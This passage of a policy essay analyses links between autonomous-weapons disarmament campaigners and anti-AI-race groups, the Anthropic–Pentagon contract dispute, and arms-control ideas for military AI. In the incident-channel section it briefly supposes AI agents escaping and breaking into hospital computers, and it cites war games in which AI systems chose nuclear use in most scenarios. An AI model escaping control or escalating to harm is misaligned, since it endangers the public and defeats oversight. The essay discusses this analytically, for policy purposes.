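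Both demands would be too weak for most anti-race groups. A company that believed it could switch off its system could argue it had met the condition on self-improvement. The slowdown resembles the pacing that Amodei proposed two months later more than it resembles a prohibition.

Stop Killer Robots would also be disappointed, because the participants did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons, even though the speakers had discussed them. The participants applied the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", only to nuclear weapons, and asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch them. They did not say what counts as reckless. An automated system would never make the final decision to launch, but a president with six minutes to accept a computer's recommendation might have little more control than an officer approving targets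 from a list.

The declaration is much firmer on nuclear weapons themselves. The participants wanted negotiations to eliminate the weapons within an agreed period, and wanted governments to strengthen the norms in both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 nuclear ban. They also asked for lower alert levels, more time for decisions and greater strategic stability, which are traditional arms control measures. Someone who rejects deterrence could still want all these measures while the weapons exist.

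Pugwash, a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, helped organise a meeting at Castel Gandolfo that called for frontier AI to slow down. This is probably the strongest sign that concern about frontier AI has spread to disarmament organisations on its own merits. But Pugwash comes from a tradition of scientists who talk to governments about nuclear war, and has long been comfortable with the language of stability. It doesn't speak for Amnesty, Human Rights Watch or the coalition's other members, which have no obligation to support anything the meeting adopted.

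### Protesters and campaigners

The street protests are weaker evidence of cooperation. PauseAI's partner at the London march in February 2026, Pull the Plug, was another AI protest group rather than a disarmament organisation. The London speech on autonomous weapons and the San Francisco chant against a war of robots both drew on a widespread fear. Stop Killer Robots may benefit if more people worry about these weapons, but groups can share a slogan without cooperating.

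PauseAI also belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to trust the country that already had the weapon. The plan is a reasonable model for anyone who wants strong international control of AI, and its rejection is a useful warning. But it has little in common with the landmine ban, which began without the great powers.

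Interest in the other direction is harder to find. Stop Killer Robots did not mention superintelligence in its 2025 report, although FLI had published its call for a prohibition in October and Beatrice Fihn, who once led the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, had signed it. In its 2024 report, the campaign celebrated Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize and described him as one of the first AI experts to support new law on autonomous weapons, but did not mention his warnings about extinction, which were much better known by then. An omission from one report is weak evidence about the views of 301 organisations, and it doesn't show that they oppose a ban on superintelligence.

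The campaign is willing to approach outsiders. In 2020 and early 2021 its members recruited Scouts in six Latin American countries, persuaded 33 faith groups to endorse a statement, and wrote a paper with a serving Argentine naval officer. In 2025 it launched an appeal to investors with Etica Funds and drafted a letter to the new Pope. All of these outsiders could help with the weapons treaty without asking the campaign to take a position on anything else.

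An alliance with the anti-race groups would be more complicated. Stop Killer Robots would have to persuade its members to take a view on superintelligence, which many of them have never needed to consider. It might also make the diplomacy harder. In 2017 a Russian ambassador dismissed even small drones as science fiction, and diplomats who want to avoid a treaty could do so more easily if the campaigners were also warning about machines that could wipe out humanity. The campaign has not given this as its reason, but it would be a sensible one.

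### How much depends on FLI

Most of the practical cooperation depends on FLI. It organised the letter and the pledge, paid for *Slaughterbots*, and funded the project with Article 36. The statement Fihn signed in support of a superintelligence ban was also FLI's. FLI is unusual among the anti-race groups because it has worked on weapons for as long as it has worked on the AI race, and has the staff to follow slow negotiations in Geneva. PauseAI relies heavily on volunteers, and ControlAI would exempt military AI from its ban.

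FLI was not responsible for all of the cooperation. Human Rights Watch found Russell before FLI existed, and the letter and the film were his ideas. Pugwash had its own reasons to be interested in AI and nuclear war. Without FLI, a few well-connected scientists might have found other sponsors, though probably with less money and fewer signatures.

The connection is fragile because it relies on so few people and one main organisation. FLI could decide that its money would do more good in a campaign for a superintelligence treaty, and Stop Killer Robots has no formal agreement to hold it to. The cooperation has also been lopsided. FLI has repeatedly helped with the campaigners' treaty on weapons, while support from the disarmament side for restricting frontier AI has come mainly from Pugwash and from individuals such as Fihn. FLI's record is good evidence that an anti-race group can work on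 humanitarian disarmament, but much weaker evidence of whether disarmament campaigners want to campaign against superintelligence.

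## Where defenders of a lead and disarmament campaigners agree

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to have military superiority over their rivals, refused to let the US armed forces use Anthropic's AI in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for rejecting his limits. On this issue Anthropic was closer to the disarmament campaigners than ControlAI was. ControlAI opposes the AI race, but its proposed ban on superintelligence would not restrict military AI.

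### A contract dispute in two courts

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025, and that September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". According to a court filing by Anthropic, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

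The Pentagon hardened its position in a memo of 9 January 2026, in which officials insisted on using commercial AI for any purpose legal under American law, regardless of the maker's policies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports. Talks over a contract worth up to $200 million stalled. Citing dates from a court opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses", and that Amodei refused on 26 February.

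Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential to it in the other. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. The label, normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Late that month the armed forces were still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

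Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She noted that officials were still discussing work with the company on its newer Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they suspected it of sabotage.

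On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find hostile intent. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary.

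Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

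On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms also forbid weapons development and battlefield management software. Those limits would be much wider than the two Anthropic describes, which cover autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Anthropic's version is easier to believe, because the appeals court also mentioned only those two, even though it ruled for the Pentagon.

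### Two limits and two kinds of reason

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for each of the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". AI could combine the records the government already buys without a warrant into a full picture of anyone's life, so this objection would grow stronger as AI improves.

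He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and his main objection to them was that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power them. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help with research on reliability. He had a strong reason to want AI made reliable enough, since he also wrote of the "existential importance" of using it to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries.

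Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called quinn wrote that the limit on surveillance was a moral line, while the one on weapons meant "not wrong but early". Anthropic would be happy to power such weapons once they worked, quinn wrote. The commenter worried that some of the company's employees and supporters had missed this. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* also describes the refusal as lasting only until the models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

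This interpretation is mostly right but leaves out a condition. Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. Someone would have to set up oversight as well as improve the software. Both conditions could be met one day, and neither requires the Pentagon to give up the weapons for good.

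Amodei did not say how reliable a weapon would have to be, and a small improvement could change whether a weapon qualifies. Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone searches a district of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters. It recognises 95% of the fighters and mistakes 1% of the civilians for fighters. It classifies about 99% of the people correctly, but it attacks 19 fighters and about 10 civilians, so about a third of the people it attacks are civilians. If engineers cut its error rate on civilians to 0.1%, it attacks about one civilian, or 5% of the total. Soldiers searching the same district might do worse, in which case anyone who objected only to the errors would have to prefer the drone.

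Human Rights Watch shares the concern about errors. In its response to the Pentagon's decision, it wrote that autonomous weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants because they cannot interpret subtle signs of a person's intentions. It also warned that built-in biases could make the weapons more dangerous for women, people of colour and people with disabilities, and that their unpredictability would make it difficult to hold an operator or developer responsible. It did not repeat its argument that killing by machine violates human dignity, although that argument is why it would oppose even a perfectly reliable weapon.

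The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did use the dignity argument. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark called fully autonomous weapons an affront to dignity and liberty, and wanted them prohibited in the United States and worldwide "even if they could be made effective". He added that they would spread easily to terrorists and hostile states and could escalate a conflict by accident. The table shows which objections from these three responses could still apply if the technology improved.

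| Objection to fully autonomous weapons | Who raised it | Could better technology remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| They attack the wrong people | Amodei, Human Rights Watch, FLI | Yes, if errors become rare enough |
| Adequate oversight does not exist | Amodei | Partly, but it also takes rules and trained people |
| Their biases harm some groups more | Human Rights Watch | Partly |
| It is hard to hold anyone responsible | Human Rights Watch | Partly, if people could predict and explain what the weapon does |
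| They violate human dignity | FLI | No |
| They spread easily and fuel escalation | FLI | No, and better weapons might spread faster |

A defender of an American lead could still oppose these weapons permanently. Jacobine argued in the same discussion that full autonomy gives law-abiding democracies no real battlefield advantage, because human reflexes are already very good, but lets a dictator rule without soldiers who might refuse to shoot. The argument about dictators is strong, and Amodei has expressed the same fear. The claim about battlefield advantage is doubtful, because good reflexes don't help a pilot when an enemy jams the radio link to the drone, while a drone that chooses its own targets can carry on without the link.

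Human Rights Watch and Amodei also wanted different remedies. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose another supplier. He asked only to keep two limits on his own product. Those limits could not stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, as OpenAI showed the same day. Human Rights Watch asked governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen the draft treaty on autonomous weapons, which would bind every state that joined, whichever company supplied it. The campaigners did not get their remedy at the November conference either.

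Anthropic could abandon its weapons limit before the technology improves. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that a company that turns down military work may simply lose it to a rival, and that Google dropped its own pledge against AI for weapons last year. In the same week as its refusal, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train new models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. But it has kept the weapons limit through nine months of lawsuits, and it puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business.

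The limit may have spread to OpenAI. The company had accepted "any lawful use" in February, but in July it published principles under which its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI. It is unclear how its principles fit with the Pentagon's insistence on deciding for itself, and that would depend on what the contracts count as directing a weapon.

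### What Anthropic still allows

*The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (Goutbeek, 2026) presents Anthropic as an opponent of killer robots. Anthropic refuses to supply fully autonomous weapons for now, but much military AI falls outside its two limits. Amodei lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses. CIGI describes Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's platform for military decisions, where it was reportedly used to plan strikes, among other tasks. American forces also reportedly used Claude when they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

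Disarmament campaigners already object to some of this work. Anthropic's limit permits Claude to draw up a list of targets for an officer to approve, because a human is still involved, but Stop Killer Robots has included such systems in its work since 2025. Dorsey and colleagues call the company's limits "quite minimal" for this reason. They add that the limit on surveillance presumably allows mass surveillance of people in other countries. A commenter from outside the United States raised the same point with unease on the Effective Altruism Forum. Amodei says he supports lawful foreign intelligence.

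The human rights groups that intervened in Anthropic's lawsuits gave the company only qualified support. In a court brief announced by Tech Justice Law, they argued that a ban on full autonomy "does not go far enough" to satisfy international and domestic law. According to Abolitionist Law Center (2026), they argued in an earlier brief that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may decide for itself what counts as lawful AI-assisted targeting. They also alleged that the Pentagon had used Claude in war crimes, which could expose Anthropic and its officers to prosecution. Other human rights specialists were friendlier. IHRB's *Anthropic's line in the sand* praised the company for insisting that there be a debate at all.

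The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the clearest response from the anti-race groups, and it was also mixed. On the day OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Tegmark commended both Anthropic and OpenAI for supporting human control of lethal force. A few days later, in *DoW vs. Anthropic*, FLI called the two limits the "bare minimum" and doubted whether the Pentagon would respect them when using OpenAI's models. It also criticised Anthropic for dropping its safety promise, and still saw the company as racing to build dangerous AI even though it had stood up to the Pentagon.

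Anthropic's refusal still helped the campaigners. Dorsey and colleagues argue that international rules will not work unless developers build them into their products, and that momentum towards a treaty could have stalled if Anthropic had given in. Diplomats who say that limits on autonomous weapons are unrealistic now have to explain why a leading supplier asked for one. But Anthropic had other aims, and Dorsey and colleagues note that it did not mention the Geneva talks when it explained its position.

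### Why arms control is a better fit

Strategists who want to preserve an American lead have more in common with arms control specialists, who accept the rivalry and try to make it safer, than with disarmament campaigners. A humanitarian treaty would require the United States to give up a weapon because of what it does to people, even if China kept its own. Arms control typically involves concessions from both countries and leaves the balance between them roughly where it was. Someone who thinks safety depends on an American lead can accept such an agreement without changing any of their important views.

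Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, propose applying anticipatory arms control to AI. Traditional agreements limit things that governments can define and count, such as missiles. Anticipatory arms control seeks restraint before armed forces depend on a technology or it becomes too hard to restrict. Shaw and colleagues focus on nuclear and biological weapons. They think much of the practical work concerns risks that fall between human extinction and a terrorist in a cave building a bomb with a chatbot's help.

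In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where two of them work, brought more than 100 people from governments, universities, American national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, California. Biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA there in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles. Three of them are that humans should keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, AI governance should strengthen "strategic stability", and developers should help governments anticipate risks. The other four concern human survival, ethical monitoring, worldwide participation, and preventing the use of AI for disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

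These principles do not require anyone to stop building more capable AI, scrap a nuclear warhead or withdraw an autonomous tank. Several leading AI companies and a number of governments have endorsed the need to continue the process. A company can endorse that without changing its plans for the next model, so the endorsements are easy to obtain and are weak evidence of restraint. Still, the organisers have brought weapons experts and AI developers together, and they plan a second conference for April 2027.

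The principle on nuclear launch could reduce danger without changing the military balance. Shaw and colleagues worry that AI in command systems could persuade a leader that he has a brief advantage, or a chance to escalate before the other side reacts. If the United States and China both kept people in charge of the decision, neither would have to give up a missile, and each would have less reason to fear a launch by mistake. FLI's newsletter reported war games by King's College London in which AI systems from three American companies used nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. Simulations lack real victims and frightened officers, so the figure is weak evidence about real crises, but it does give rival governments a common reason to keep AI away from the launch decision.

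Confidence-building measures are even more modest. They reassure a rival without limiting any weapon, such as through a hotline, advance notice of a test, or an exchange of information about how each side checks its weapons. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is one such measure.

Such a channel works only if it carries information that a dishonest government would be reluctant to provide. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escapes and breaks into Chinese hospital computers, and Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. An attacker would say the same, so the call alone gives Beijing no reason to change its estimate. Now suppose Washington also hands over the agents' records and lets Chinese experts watch it shut them down. If an innocent government would always do this and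 an attacker would do it one time in ten, then 100 such incidents would include 80 accidents and 2 attacks with full disclosure. Beijing's estimate should therefore fall to 2 in 82, or about 2.4%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the two governments need to settle in advance what they will disclose to each other.

Defenders of a lead will worry about giving away too much information. At a conference on military AI in November, Caroline Zier, who leads national security strategy at OpenAI and used to work at the Pentagon, advised American negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for their own. Arms control negotiators have always haggled over such terms, but a disarmament campaigner would first ask what the exchange did for civilians.

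Arms control suits some defenders of a lead better than others. The entente strategy aims for lasting military superiority, which can destroy the stability that arms control is meant to protect. If American AI could find every Chinese missile submarine, China might fear that it could no longer retaliate, and so prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack. A strategist who wants a few months' lead to work on safety can accept a secure Chinese deterrent, but one who hopes for another victory like the one over the Soviet Union in 1991 has to hope that the deterrent stops mattering. Shaw and colleagues also warn that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy. The entente would begin as a coalition of such states.

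Arms control is also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. That year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already deleted every reference to AI from the draft. If governments cannot renew limits on weapons they have counted for decades, they may also struggle to agree on limits for AI systems, which they can barely define. This is a good reason to begin with hotlines and notifications, which governments can arrange without a treaty.

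### Whether safer weapons become more acceptable

Humanitarian campaigners have a serious objection to measures like these. A rule that a person must authorise every nuclear launch implies that there is a proper way to launch a nuclear weapon. Supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban have tried to make the weapon shameful however carefully its owners handle it, so they don't want those owners to gain a reputation for careful handling. Similarly, a government that announces a drone swarm test in advance is treating the swarm as ordinary military equipment. It could then tell diplomats in Geneva that it is already behaving responsibly and doesn't need a treaty.

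A defender of arms control would reply that these measures can gain the support of powers that reject a ban. The United States and Russia might agree to keep AI out of launch decisions, since each would be safer if the other did so. Preventing a single mistaken launch could save more civilians than the landmine treaty has, and a ban that the nuclear powers ignore would do little to prevent such a launch.

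Each side has some historical support. The weak restrictions governments placed on landmines in 1980 did not prevent a ban 17 years later. But the Cold War agreements on hotlines and missile defences made nuclear rivalry more orderly without bringing abolition noticeably closer. The obvious difference is that most armies could manage without mines, while the nuclear powers believed their survival depended on the bomb. Autonomous weapons probably still fall somewhere between the two.

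Some measures also carry a greater risk of legitimising a weapon than others. A hotline for AI incidents only provides a way to talk, so a campaigner could support it without endorsing any weapon. Human control of nuclear launch is compatible with abolition if governments promise it only for as long as the weapons exist, and the participants at Castel Gandolfo asked for both human control and abolition. A code of conduct for "responsible" autonomous weapons is much harder for campaigners to accept, because it would have to specify what kind of machine is allowed to decide whom to kill.
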